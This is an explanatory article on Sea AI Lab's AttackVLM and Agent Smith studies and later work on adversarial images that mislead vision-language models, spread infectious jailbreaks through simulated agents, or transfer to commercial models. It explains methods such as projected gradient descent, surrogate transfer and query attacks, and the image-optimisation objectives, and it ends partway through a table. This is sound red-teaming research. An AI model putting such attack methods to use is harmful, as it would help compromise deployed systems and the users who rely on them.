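# Sea AI Lab's research on attacking vision-language models and multimodal agents

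## The two studies and the ideas behind them

Sea AI Lab is the research arm of Sea Limited, a Singaporean consumer internet company. In 2023 and 2024 it led two studies of adversarial images and their effects on vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take in images and text and answer in text. An image is adversarial if someone has changed its pixels by computation, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it or behaves as the attacker chose. The first study, AttackVLM, tried to make VLMs describe a picture as something it does not show. The second, Agent Smith, placed VLMs in a simulated population of chatting agents and followed one adversarial image as it passed between them.

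### The lab and the authors

Sea Limited, founded in 2009, runs the games publisher Garena, the shopping platform Shopee and a digital payments business. According to Sea AI Lab's *About Us* page, the lab exists to develop long-term technology for those businesses and for new ones. Its research overview, *Advancing AI across diverse frontiers*, lists five directions: AI for science (mostly quantum chemistry), AI systems, trustworthy AI, generative AI and language models. The image studies fall under trustworthy AI. According to the lab's *Trustworthy AI* page, this work includes red-teaming language models, VLMs and agents, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. Members of the group have also published on attacks against text-only models and on adversarial training, a defence that hardens a model by training it on attacked inputs.

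*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* presented an attack known as AttackVLM, after the paper's project page. It appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2023. Yunqing Zhao, of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, did the work as an intern at Sea AI Lab and contributed equally with Tianyu Pang, a research scientist there. Pang, Chao Du of the lab and Ngai-Man Cheung of Zhao's university were the corresponding authors. The other authors were Min Lin, also of the lab, and researchers from Tsinghua University and Renmin University of China.

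*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) moved from attacking single models to attacking populations of agents. Pang led the project, and Xiangming Gu of the National University of Singapore and Xiaosen Zheng of Singapore Management University worked on it as interns at the lab. The three contributed equally and rolled dice to decide the order of their names. Du and Lin took part again, and Pang was a corresponding author along with Ye Wang and Jing Jiang, from the interns' two universities. Neither university had taken part in AttackVLM. The lab posted the paper in February 2024, and it appeared later that year in the proceedings of ICML, another of the field's main conferences.

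Pang has since left for Tencent. TMTPost's *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan* reported that Pang announced the move on 29 January 2026. KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan* gave 4 February as the start date and described the role as chief research scientist of the team behind Tencent's Hunyuan models.

### How a model turns a picture into text

A typical VLM works in two stages. First, a neural network called an image encoder turns the pixels into a vector, which is a long list of numbers representing what the picture contains. A language model then takes those numbers and the user's text as input and writes an answer. Zhao and colleagues write this process as a function, p(x; c_in) → c_out, where x is the image, c_in is the input text and c_out is the output text. c_in is the question in question answering and is empty in captioning.

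The language model in such a design receives a vector representing the image, not the pixels. If an attacker can alter a photograph of a dog until its vector resembles that of a sports car, the language model will probably write about a car.

CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the most important encoder here. It is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained so that the vector of a picture is close to the vector of a sentence that describes it. Both encoders produce vectors with the same number of entries, so multiplying an image's vector by a sentence's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score that is higher when the two match better.

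The two studies use CLIP in three ways. In AttackVLM, the attacker uses CLIP's image encoder as a stand-in for a model that the attacker cannot inspect. The researchers then use CLIP's text encoders to compute the CLIP score of the victim model's answer, which is its similarity to the sentence the attacker wanted. In Agent Smith, the agents themselves use CLIP to pick an image from memory. The typical range of CLIP scores depends on what is compared. A picture and a sentence that describes it score around 0.3 in AttackVLM's tests, while two unrelated sentences often score above 0.4.

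Why can changes too small to see move the vector so far? Let s(x) be the similarity between image x and the attacker's chosen sentence. An attacker who has the encoder's weights (the numbers that training settled on) can calculate, for each value i in the image, the slope gᵢ: how fast s rises as that value rises. For a small change δ to the image,

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every value by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. This raises the similarity by a total of ε Σ|gᵢ|. Each value adds almost nothing, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and their effects add up. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the changes it causes mostly cancel. If all the slopes were equally steep, the calculated pattern would move the similarity about 390 times as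 far as random noise typically does.

Real encoders are not linear, so this arithmetic holds only for small changes. AttackVLM therefore takes many small steps, recalculating the slopes at each one and moving any value that exceeds the limit back to it. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on the encoders alone before they turned to whole VLMs. They paired each of 50,000 photographs with a randomly chosen, unrelated caption and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, about 3 per cent. With one common version of CLIP, the unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to their assigned captions, while pictures that an image generator had made from those captions averaged 0.313. When the researchers altered the photographs to match the generated pictures, the similarity rose to 0.302.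 When they altered them to match the caption's vector instead, it rose to 0.570, much higher than for the pictures generated from the captions. Each image took about 0.6 seconds.

These figures come from attacks on an encoder whose weights the attacker had, and they do not predict how well the images work on other models. When the researchers tried the images on other models, those with the higher score did worse.

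The slopes explain how small changes add up, but AttackVLM does not settle the harder question of why training leaves encoders so sensitive to patterns that people cannot see. Zhao and colleagues magnified some of their changes tenfold and found no trace of the target in them, either by eye or with a captioning model. They took this to indicate that large VLMs are "inherently vulnerable", though a few illustrated cases are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

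### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, which describes the conditions under which the attacker operates. AttackVLM divides the threat model into the attacker's knowledge, goal and capabilities.

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's design and weights, and so can calculate gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, such as the text returned by an online service. AttackVLM combines two methods that work with black-box access. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the image on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and then uses it unchanged on the victim model. The success of this method depends heavily on how similar the two models are. In a query attack, the attacker sends the victim many slightly different images, compares the answers, and estimates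 which changes bring the answer closer to the target.

The AttackVLM paper discusses GPT-4 at length, but OpenAI kept that model's weights private. For reproducibility, the researchers tested open models that anyone could download. They imposed the black-box condition themselves by treating these models as if the researchers could see only their answers.

An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular answer. A targeted attack is harder because few of the possible wrong answers match the intended one. It need not be a jailbreak, which makes a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, an attack that makes a model report a skateboard that isn't in the picture only has to make it misidentify what the image shows, because developers don't train models to refuse to mention skateboards.

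Capabilities are the limits on what the attacker may alter. The usual limit on an image is a perturbation budget ε, which AttackVLM sets at 8:

max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ 8

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and i runs over every value in the image. The rule limits how much any single value can change, but not how many values can change. AttackVLM's attacker may not change the user's question.

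Agent Smith uses the same kind of budget for some of its images, at 8 and at looser settings. For others, it lets the attacker repaint a thin border around the picture in any colours. Gu and colleagues present both rules as ways to keep the change imperceptible. This is more plausible for the small pixel changes than for the border, which an attentive person might well notice. A real attacker is not bound by either rule, but budgets make studies comparable and support the claim that a person looking at the image would see nothing wrong.

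### The two designs compared

Agent Smith's victims are multimodal agents, which here means VLMs with a memory and a way to search it. Each agent keeps a record of recent conversation and an image album, a store of recent pictures from which the oldest drops out when the store is full. In every round the simulation pairs the agents at random, one to ask and one to answer. The asking agent writes a short plan, uses CLIP to find the picture in its album that best fits the plan, and sends that picture with a question. The answering agent replies and saves the picture in its own album. That last step is what lets an image travel. (A post by Gu and colleagues on the lab's website puts the picture in the asking agent's album, which is a slip: the asking agent already had it.)

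The attacker's image must therefore meet more conditions than an image in AttackVLM. The search must select it whatever the plan says, and it must make both the asking and the answering agent produce the harmful text, whatever they have been talking about. Gu and colleagues call the result an infectious jailbreak because compromised agents pass it on with no further help from the attacker. They optimised the image on the agents' own VLM and on the CLIP encoders that search the albums, using 512 records of ordinary conversation from a separate run of 64 agents. This requires white-box access to the models and a sample of the agents' conversations.

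| | AttackVLM, by Zhao and colleagues | Agent Smith, by Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Black-box: the attacker works from surrogates and may query the victim | White-box: the attacker builds the image on the agents' own models |
| Goal | A chosen, harmless description | A preset harmful output that spreads to other agents |
| Victims | Six open VLMs, from BLIP (224 million parameters) to MiniGPT-4 (14.1 billion) | Simulated agents, mostly running the open VLM LLaVA-1.5 |
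| What counts as success | A higher CLIP score between the answer and the chosen text, with no pass mark | An exact match with the preset text |
| Scale | One model at a time | Usually 256 agents, at most one million (a run that began with 1,024 carriers of the image) |

The CLIP score is a lenient measure of success because partly right answers can raise the average. A higher average therefore doesn't show how many answers a person would accept as the attacker's description. Exact matching is stricter and counts a harmful answer as a failure if a single word differs, so Gu and colleagues point out that their count may be too low.

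Only *Agent Smith* deals with refusals. Before the attacks, its researchers gave 574 harmful strings from AdvBench, a standard test set, to the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model and read the responses. In 28 cases, the model went along with the string despite its safety training. The researchers dropped those strings so that a successful attack would mean the image had overcome the safety training. AttackVLM has no such step and needs none, because its targets are captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. *Agent Smith* nevertheless cites AttackVLM among reports that adversarial images can jailbreak VLMs, although AttackVLM's examples show harmless subjects such as teddy bears and astronauts on horseback.

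AttackVLM's success against models it treated as closed is no evidence that a transferred image would break a model's refusals. Agent Smith's image spread through a population of agents, but that doesn't show it would work on agents whose models the attacker has never seen. Its test on a mixed population doesn't show this either, because half the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran another VLM, InstructBLIP, and the researchers used both models to build the image. Neither paper's main experiments tested the most alarming attack a reader might infer from combining the two, an image that overrides refusals across a population of agents running unknown models.

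## Experiments on single models

Zhao and colleagues tried three objectives that an attacker could maximise to make a VLM misdescribe a photograph without access to its weights. Two need only a surrogate model, while the third uses the attacked model's answers.

### Text, picture and answer matching

In the formulas below, x′ is the altered photograph, which must stay within the perturbation budget, and c* is the sentence the attacker wants the victim to produce. f is the surrogate's image encoder and g is its text encoder.

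The most direct method is text matching. The attacker moves the photograph's vector towards the vector of the chosen sentence:

max f(x′) · g(c*)

For picture matching, the attacker first gives the sentence to an image generator h, such as Stable Diffusion, and then moves the photograph's vector towards that of the generated picture:

max f(x′) · f(h(c*))

The attacker needs only the finished picture from h, so a closed service such as Midjourney will do.

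Answer matching brings in the victim model p. The attacker sends it the altered photograph with a question, c_in, and compares the answer with the chosen sentence:

max g(p(x′; c_in)) · g(c*)

The attacker can't calculate slopes through a model whose weights are hidden, so this method estimates them from queries. Let s(x′) be the similarity being maximised. The attacker adds N random patterns δₙ to the photograph, scaled by σ, and records how much each one changes s:

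slope ≈ (1/Nσ) Σ [s(x′ + σδₙ) − s(x′)] δₙ

A pattern gets a positive weight if it brings the answer closer to the target and a negative weight if it takes it further away. This gives a very rough estimate of the true slope. With 100 patterns and a 224-by-224 colour image, the correlation between the two would be about 0.03, even if the victim responded smoothly. The researchers therefore started the query attack from an image they had already altered by picture matching. In a test on UniDiffuser, one of the victims, combining transfer and queries worked better than either alone within the same total budget.

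Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons why picture matching might transfer better than text matching, even though text matching scored much higher on the surrogate. First, earlier research had found that models like CLIP may treat a sentence much like a bag of words, capturing little of how the words fit together, which makes the sentence's vector a poor guide to the scene. Second, direct optimisation may overfit by exploiting quirks in how one surrogate links pictures to words, which other models need not share. They did not test these interpretations separately.

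### What the scores show

The photographs came from ImageNet, and their targets were again random, unrelated MS-COCO captions. Stable Diffusion generated the target images. The victims were six open models, and the budget was 8. The table shows the similarity between the victims' answers and the target captions, averaged over five CLIP text encoders.

| Victim | Parameters | Unaltered photograph | Picture matching | Picture matching plus queries |
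|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 224 million | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 1.4 billion | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 1.7 billion | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.7 billion | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 13.3 billion | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.1 billion | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

LLaVA's answers to unaltered photographs scored 0.388 against unrelated captions. Picture matching raised this by an average of only 0.012, so an attacker who could try only one transferred image would have achieved almost nothing on average. Querying the model then added 0.142, or 92 per cent of the total gain, but took about 800 queries per image, in eight steps of 100. A commercial service might well notice that many nearly identical uploads.

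Img2Prompt shows the same pattern, with 0.015 from transfer and 0.315 from queries. For BLIP and UniDiffuser, transfer contributed more than queries. BLIP's result may be weaker evidence about transfer than the others, because the paper lists BLIP as both a surrogate and a victim.

The paper's abstract mentions "a surprisingly high success rate", but this table shows average similarity, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The measure also favours the query attack, which maximises similarity in a CLIP text encoder and is then scored with other CLIP text encoders. The gain appears with all five encoders, so it is not specific to one of them, but they are all from the same family.

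In one of the paper's examples, MiniGPT-4's answer partly matched the target caption. The photograph showed a carp in a net, and the target caption described a teenager skateboarding beside some stairs. MiniGPT-4 described a person skateboarding through a mesh fence, perhaps because of the net in the photograph, and did not mention stairs. It continued to describe a skateboarder when the researchers asked follow-up questions.

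Text matching did worse than picture matching on all six models. It had much effect only on UniDiffuser, with a score of 0.656; on the other five it raised the score by between 0.009 and 0.033. In the NeurIPS version, the text-matching rows for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical in all six figures (five encoders and the average), although the two models' scores for unaltered photographs differ. This looks like a copying error, so at least one of the two results is probably wrong, but the scores in the table above aren't affected.

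Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only with digital files fed straight to the models. They leave attacks through a camera, such as one on a robot or a car, to future work. They also saved their images in a lossless format, because compression might have weakened the attack. In an appendix, they write that success is "not one hundred percent" and show failures in which LLaVA described something between the original scene and the target. They report that running the optimisation for longer could fix such cases within the same budget, but they don't say how common the failures were.

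### Counting successes

In *Chain of Attack* (CVPR 2025), Xie, Bie and colleagues argued that the CLIP score doesn't show whether an attack worked. They had a language model compare each answer with the original description and the target. It gave 1 point if the answer matched the target, 0.5 if it matched neither, and 0 if it still described the original.

They then reran AttackVLM's two transfer methods on five models, with the same budget of 8. On UniDiffuser, picture matching had a targeted success rate of 90.0 per cent and a CLIP score of 0.700. On ViECap, a captioning model, the CLIP score was higher, at 0.754, but the success rate was lower, at 76.6 per cent, so one measure cannot simply be converted into the other. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate was only 2.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.6 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

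Even these low figures may overstate how often the attack succeeded. Xie and colleagues define the targeted rate as the average of the judge's scores, so an answer that matches neither description counts as half a success. They also report how often the model was fooled in any way, which was 4.7 per cent for the smaller LLaVA. If they applied their definition as written, doubling that model's targeted rate and subtracting its fooled rate gives the share of full successes, about 0.5 per cent.

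Xie and colleagues' own attack captions the altered picture at every step and uses the caption to guide the next change. It also pushes the picture away from its original meaning. The attack fooled the smaller LLaVA model 28.4 per cent of the time, with a targeted rate of 14.5 per cent. For the larger model, the figures were 24.3 and 12.3 per cent. By the same calculation, full hits were still below 1 per cent on both models.

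They conclude that larger models resist attacks better and that fooling a large model is much easier than steering it. The evidence about size is thin. The LLaVA models were far more robust than the small captioning models, but the two groups also differ in design, and the two LLaVA models scored about the same. In AttackVLM's table, transfer attacks shifted the output of the largest model, MiniGPT-4, seven times as far as that of the much smaller Img2Prompt.

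There is stronger evidence that fooling a model is easier than steering it. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four small open VLMs using the weights of the models' image encoders. At the smallest perturbation budget, about 13 steps out of 255, at least 93 per cent of untargeted attacks succeeded on every model. Targeted success ranged from 2 per cent on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41 per cent on Granite-Vision. So steering can be hard even for an attacker who has the encoder's weights. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) found a similar gap on a commercial model, Claude 3.5, where transferred images fooled the model 67 per cent of the time and steered it to the target 26 per cent of the time.

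### Transfer to commercial models

AttackVLM's 2023 scores are dated because they came from tests on early open models, and later researchers mostly use the method as a baseline. In May 2026, Yuan, Mao and colleagues published tests of it against six commercial models in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Each model described both the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. A rating above 0.5 counted as success, so the model had to describe roughly the right subject but didn't have to produce a particular sentence. The perturbation budget was 16, twice that of the original AttackVLM tests.

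AttackVLM succeeded once in 100 attempts on GPT-5.2 and never on the other five models. With no successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, but is unlikely to be much higher. The test covered only transfer attacks, so it doesn't show how well AttackVLM's query-based attack would work against these models.

Newer transfer attacks did far better under the same rules. Pang and Du, who worked on AttackVLM, also helped develop one of them, FOA-Attack. It compares the vectors of individual patches as well as the vector of the whole image, and uses several surrogates. Yuan and colleagues' own method, FRA-Attack, also filters out the parts of the calculated changes that seem specific to one surrogate.

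| Targeted success, per cent | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3 | 51.3 | 30.9 |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| FRA-Attack, victim in reasoning mode | 46.1 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| FRA-Attack, one surrogate instead of three | 6 | 23 | 14 |

Much of the improvement depends on using several surrogates, since a change that works on three different encoders is more likely to work on a fourth. Reasoning hardly helped the victim models resist the attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before reasoning begins, and that more reasoning cannot recover what was lost.

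Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, extended FOA-Attack and tested newer models, again with a budget of 16. They used five surrogates and 1,000 pairs of images for each victim model. Their attack succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time on average against six commercial models. In August 2026 they tested five more recent models, and the average was 66.7 per cent, with 55.7 to 61.4 per cent on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6 on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 on Gemini 3.7 Flash. They also ran Chain of Attack on the first six models with the same surrogates and budget. It succeeded only about 0.1 per cent of the time, so more surrogates and a looser budget are evidently not enough to make an older method effective.

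The researchers who developed these attacks also ran the tests, but their results agree well where they overlap. For the earlier attack M-Attack-V2, Yuan and colleagues measured 37.9 per cent on GPT-5.4, and Jia and colleagues measured 38.3 per cent. A third team reached 60.8 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7 with its own method, described in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026).

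Newer models are not reliably safer. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models harder to fool than the small GPT-4.1 models when they had to judge whether a picture matched a text. In Jia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks somewhat better than their predecessors, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Most of these tests sent images to the models through APIs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, all three described an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. A few chosen examples can't establish a success rate, but they show that the attack can work despite any processing those products apply to uploaded images.

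### Why image jailbreaks have not transferred in the same way

A jailbreak gets a model to give useful answers to harmful requests, which is different from getting a commercial model to report elephants in a pizza. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would jailbreak models they had not attacked. They used more than 40 open VLMs and optimised each image to make harmful answers more probable. Every image jailbroke the models it was optimised on, but almost none worked on any other model. Optimising one image against eight models at once did not help it transfer to others.

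The researchers found that attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. When several VLMs started from the same weights and differed only in extra training data, an image made to attack one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5 per cent. Images made to attack eight close relatives of a target model together transferred almost completely to the target, but they still failed on a relative trained in two stages instead of one.

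Safety training does not seem to explain why jailbreaks fail to transfer, even though a jailbreak has to overcome it and a misdescription does not. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no transfer whether or not the language model had received such training, and a shared image encoder made no difference either. The obstacle therefore seems to lie in how a particular language model uses the encoder's output.

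Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation along these lines. They consider a network that turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network can rotate all the internal vectors and adjust w to compensate, so that it gives the same output for every input. Any change to the input then has the same effect on both networks. But a change δ made directly to the internal vector moves the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is a matrix describing the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network keeps, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) of its strength on the second, or about 1.2 per cent when H is 4,096.

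Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of a VLM's language model, while an image acts more like a direct change to its internal vectors. In their experiments, text jailbreaks built on two VLMs had success rates from 0 to 100 per cent on 14 others. Image jailbreaks transferred only between models whose internal vectors were closely aligned after the image encoder's output had been converted for the language model.

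Misdescription attacks also use images, but they transfer between models better than image jailbreaks do, probably because the attacker has to control a different part of the system. Pictures are ordinary input to the image encoder, and encoders trained on similar data tend to interpret them in similar ways. Many VLMs even share the same encoder. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Break the Visual Perception* that images altered to disrupt a shared encoder misled several VLMs, whatever question the models were asked. If the encoder's output represents elephants, any competent language model will report elephants in its own way. A jailbreak image, however, has to push a particular language model towards answers it would not otherwise give, through internal vectors that are arranged differently in other models. This explanation fits the results, including the finding that reasoning did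 not help, but none of these papers tests it directly on both kinds of attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a harder goal. They wanted a single image that would make a model give useful answers to many harmful requests, whereas the commercial tests only require the model to name the attacker's chosen subject in a short description. They state that they do not claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. Their experiments also came before the methods that raised the success rate of targeted misdescription attacks on commercial models from almost zero to more than half.

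## The mathematics and simulation of spread

Gu and colleagues studied how far one adversarial image would spread through a population of chatting agents if the attacker did nothing after planting it. They first used a model from epidemiology, then ran simulations with up to a million agents. The model's predictions closely match the simulation results, but the million-agent run began with far more agents carrying the image than the paper's abstract implies.

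### One round of chat

Each agent has a text history of its last three exchanges, an album of ten pictures and a role. The agents' names come from a collection of real names, while the pictures and the rest of each role (species, hobby, catchphrase) come from datasets about the video game Animal Crossing.

In each round, the simulation randomly splits the N agents into N/2 askers and N/2 answerers and pairs them. The asker uses CLIP to pick the image in its album that best fits its plan, then asks about it. Both agents add the exchange to their text histories, but only the answerer adds the image to its album, so images can travel only from asker to answerer.

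To take over the population, the attacker's image has to be retrieved from the album whatever the plan, make the asker produce the harmful question and make the answerer produce the harmful answer. The researchers scored the first condition by the CLIP similarity between the image and plans recorded from ordinary chats, and the other two by the probabilities that the VLM gave to the harmful text as a question and as an answer. They then altered the image to raise a weighted sum of the three scores. Retrieval is the easiest condition to meet, because the image only has to outrank the nine other pictures in the album, while the other two each require the VLM to produce a particular sentence word for word.

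### The rule and its threshold

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. The model has three rates. The spread rate β is the chance that a carrier passes the image on when it asks the question. The recovery rate γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The symptom rate α is the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully.

A pair can produce a new carrier only if the asker has the image and the answerer doesn't, which happens with probability c(1 − c). There are N/2 pairs, so a round creates Nβc(1 − c)/2 new carriers on average, while γNc old ones lose the image. Dividing by N gives the next round's share:

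c_next = (1 − γ)c + βc(1 − c)/2

In a large population the actual number stays close to this average. The share of agents behaving harmfully is αc.

The carrier share stops changing when gains equal losses, that is, when β(1 − c)/2 = γ. Solving for c gives the resting level:

c = 1 − 2γ/β

This is above zero only if β is more than twice γ. Otherwise the image dies out, however many agents carried it at first. The factor of two arises because only the agent asking the question can pass on the image. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and asks the question in half of them, so while carriers are rare, each one passes it on about β/(2γ) times. If that number is below one, each generation of carriers is smaller than the last.

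With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, the share of agents carrying the image settles at 75 per cent, and with α = 0.95 about 71 per cent of agents behave harmfully. Gu and colleagues simulated 16,384 agents at chosen rates, and the resulting curves matched the predictions. The match confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that agents running a real VLM have constant rates.

Above the threshold, the infected share rises only until it reaches the resting level, which can be low. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the image persists in only 20 per cent of agents. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, use the same rule but overstate its implications when they infer that the infected share keeps rising above the threshold until compromise is widespread.

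### Why time grows with the logarithm of the population

While carriers are rare, almost every answerer they meet is new to the image, so each round multiplies their number by about 1 + β/2 − γ. In the best case for the attacker (β = 1, γ = 0) the factor is 1.5, because half the carriers are askers and each of them adds one more. Growth by a constant factor takes a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the population:

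rounds ≈ ln N / ln(1 + β/2 − γ) + a constant

Doubling the population therefore adds less than two rounds in the best case.

This is a general feature of spread under random mixing. In *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, Doerr and Kostrygin (2023) studied processes in which nobody forgets the rumour. They proved that if the number of informed members at first grows by a factor of 1 + g per round, the expected time to reach a fixed share of n members is the logarithm of n to the base 1 + g, give or take a constant. Here g is 1/2. They also proved that the chance of needing r extra rounds shrinks exponentially as r grows, so long delays are rare.

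Reaching every agent takes longer than reaching most of them. Near the end, an agent without the image gets it in any round in which it answers, so the number of agents still without it halves each round. In a population of a million, that final stage takes roughly another 20 rounds, so the words "almost all" in the paper's claim matter.

Gu and colleagues replaced the round-by-round rule with a differential equation to get a formula for the whole curve. Because growth compounds continuously in the equation, it somewhat overstates the speed of the spread. They use it to calculate that infecting a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, while the round-by-round rule, which describes the actual chats, gives 17.

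### What happened with 256 agents

Most of the experiments used 256 agents running the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, with the image planted in one of them. The researchers averaged results over five harmful target sentences. They report the share of agents producing the harmful text in a given round (the current infection ratio) and the share that has done so at least once (the cumulative ratio).

By round 24, the cumulative ratio was above 99 per cent and the current ratio was about 98 or 99 per cent for all four main perturbation budgets. Neither of two rival attacks infected any agents. One used a picture containing written instructions, and the other planted a persuasive message in an agent's chat history. The written-picture attack came from work on GPT-4V, so its failure on LLaVA-1.5 is weak evidence about other agents. A third rival, which attacks one new agent per round with an image that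 doesn't spread, would reach 32 agents in 32 rounds, an eighth of the population, even if every attempt succeeded.

More varied conversation slightly slowed the image's spread. When the prompts led to short, similar replies, about 90 per cent of agents were behaving harmfully in round 16. When the prompts told agents to act in character, which produced longer and more varied replies, the figure was between 81 and 87 per cent. The rule with β = 1 and γ = 0 predicts 83 per cent. In the short-reply runs, the cumulative ratios at rounds 8, 16 and 24 were identical for all four budgets. The images were probably working almost every time, so only the random pairings limited their spread.

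Lengthening the text history from 3 exchanges to as many as 15 made little difference. Album size mattered more, because newer pictures push the image out of an agent's album. The ranges below cover the four budgets.

| Pictures in each album | Agents behaving harmfully in round 16, per cent | First round at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44–56 | 23.0–23.8 |
| 4 | 72–80 | 18.2–19.0 |
| 6 | 86–90 | 16.2–18.0 |
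| 10 | 78–90 | 16.6–18.4 |

The attack worked slightly less well with albums of 10 pictures than with albums of 6. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the larger album holding more ordinary pictures that might match the plan better than the attacker's.

The model also underestimates how far the image spreads when albums are shortest. An image in an album of 2 survives until the agent has stored two more pictures, which takes about four rounds because an agent answers in half of them. That suggests a recovery rate γ of 1/4 and, even with β = 1, a resting level of 50 per cent, but in the simulation the harmful share passed 90 per cent. The likely reason is that once the image is common, most new pictures are copies of it, so it rarely drops out. Recovery therefore slows as the image spreads, while the model keeps γ constant. The threshold is less affected because it depends on what happens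 while carriers are still rare.

The attack also worked on the larger LLaVA-1.5 and on InstructBLIP, and in the mixed population almost all agents of both kinds were infected by the end. But its success depended heavily on how well the researchers had optimised the image. In a preliminary comparison of four optimisation routines, the best image from each infected between 33 and 81 per cent of agents by round 16.

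In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently reran the attack on 128 agents as a baseline for a defence and saw slower spread. With pixel changes of up to 8 steps, the cumulative ratio at round 16 was 37 per cent, compared with 89 per cent in the original, although the image should spread sooner through a population half the size. With an 8-pixel border, it was 69 per cent, compared with 92 per cent in the original. In both reruns the current ratio still peaked at 99 per cent. (For two of the team's other baselines, the reported current ratio at round 16 is higher than the cumulative one, which is impossible, so at least some of those entries are wrong.) Luck in the first few pairings can shift a single run by a few rounds, and the team may have built less effective images. Their results support the claim that the image eventually reaches nearly every agent more than they support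 the original timing.

### When the image spread but the harmful text did not

Some attacks failed when the border was narrower than 6 pixels or the pixel changes were smaller than 8 steps. Gu and colleagues examined three failures with a 4-pixel border. The infection ratio rose very slowly in one, dropped suddenly in another, and stayed low throughout in the third.

In all three, β remained high, and agents kept retrieving the image and passing it on. But α fell, so fewer carriers produced the target sentence. The researchers suggest that as the agents kept talking, their histories diverged from the recorded chats used to build the image. Retrieval may have continued to work because the image only needs a higher similarity score than the other pictures in the album.

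The symptom rate does not appear in the rule for c, so in the model an image can fill a population while causing few visible symptoms. Wu and colleagues describe a closer link between symptoms and spread, in which harmful text in an agent's history makes the agent more likely to retrieve the image again. The three failures show that an image can keep spreading even when this effect is small.

They were also only partial failures, because the researchers counted a response as harmful only if it matched the target exactly. In one case an agent replaced a few words of an abusive sentence with equally abusive ones. In another it repeated the whole target and then asked about the colour of the sky in the picture. The researchers rescored the outputs with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share and gives identical texts a score of 1. Average scores in round 31 were 0.83,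 0.58 and 0.63. A toxicity detector, which also scores from 0 to 1, gave 0.95, 0.63 and 0.58. Exact matching therefore undercounts harm, most of all with small budgets and only slightly where the ratio is already near 100 per cent.

### One seed or 1,024

*Agent Smith* claims in its full title that a single image can jailbreak one million agents. Gu and colleagues write in the ICML proceedings abstract that the attacker needs to jailbreak only one agent. According to the caption of the paper's opening chart, the attacker gives the image to one randomly chosen agent among a million, and nearly all are infected after 27 to 31 rounds.

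The main text and an appendix describe a different experiment. To save computing time, the researchers began with the same image in the albums of 1,024 of the 1,048,576 (2²⁰) agents, making one agent in 1,024 a carrier. They also used only one harmful target, whereas the smaller experiments averaged over five.

Comparing the rule's predictions with the results can settle which description fits. The table shows these predictions for both starting points, with β = 1 and γ = 0. Setting γ to zero is reasonable here because an image in an album of ten lasts about 20 rounds even if no further copies arrive.

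| Round | Predicted from 1,024 carriers | Predicted from 1 carrier | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 96.3% | 0.7% | 96.23% |
| 27 | 99.9% | 5% | About 100% (caption's range begins) |
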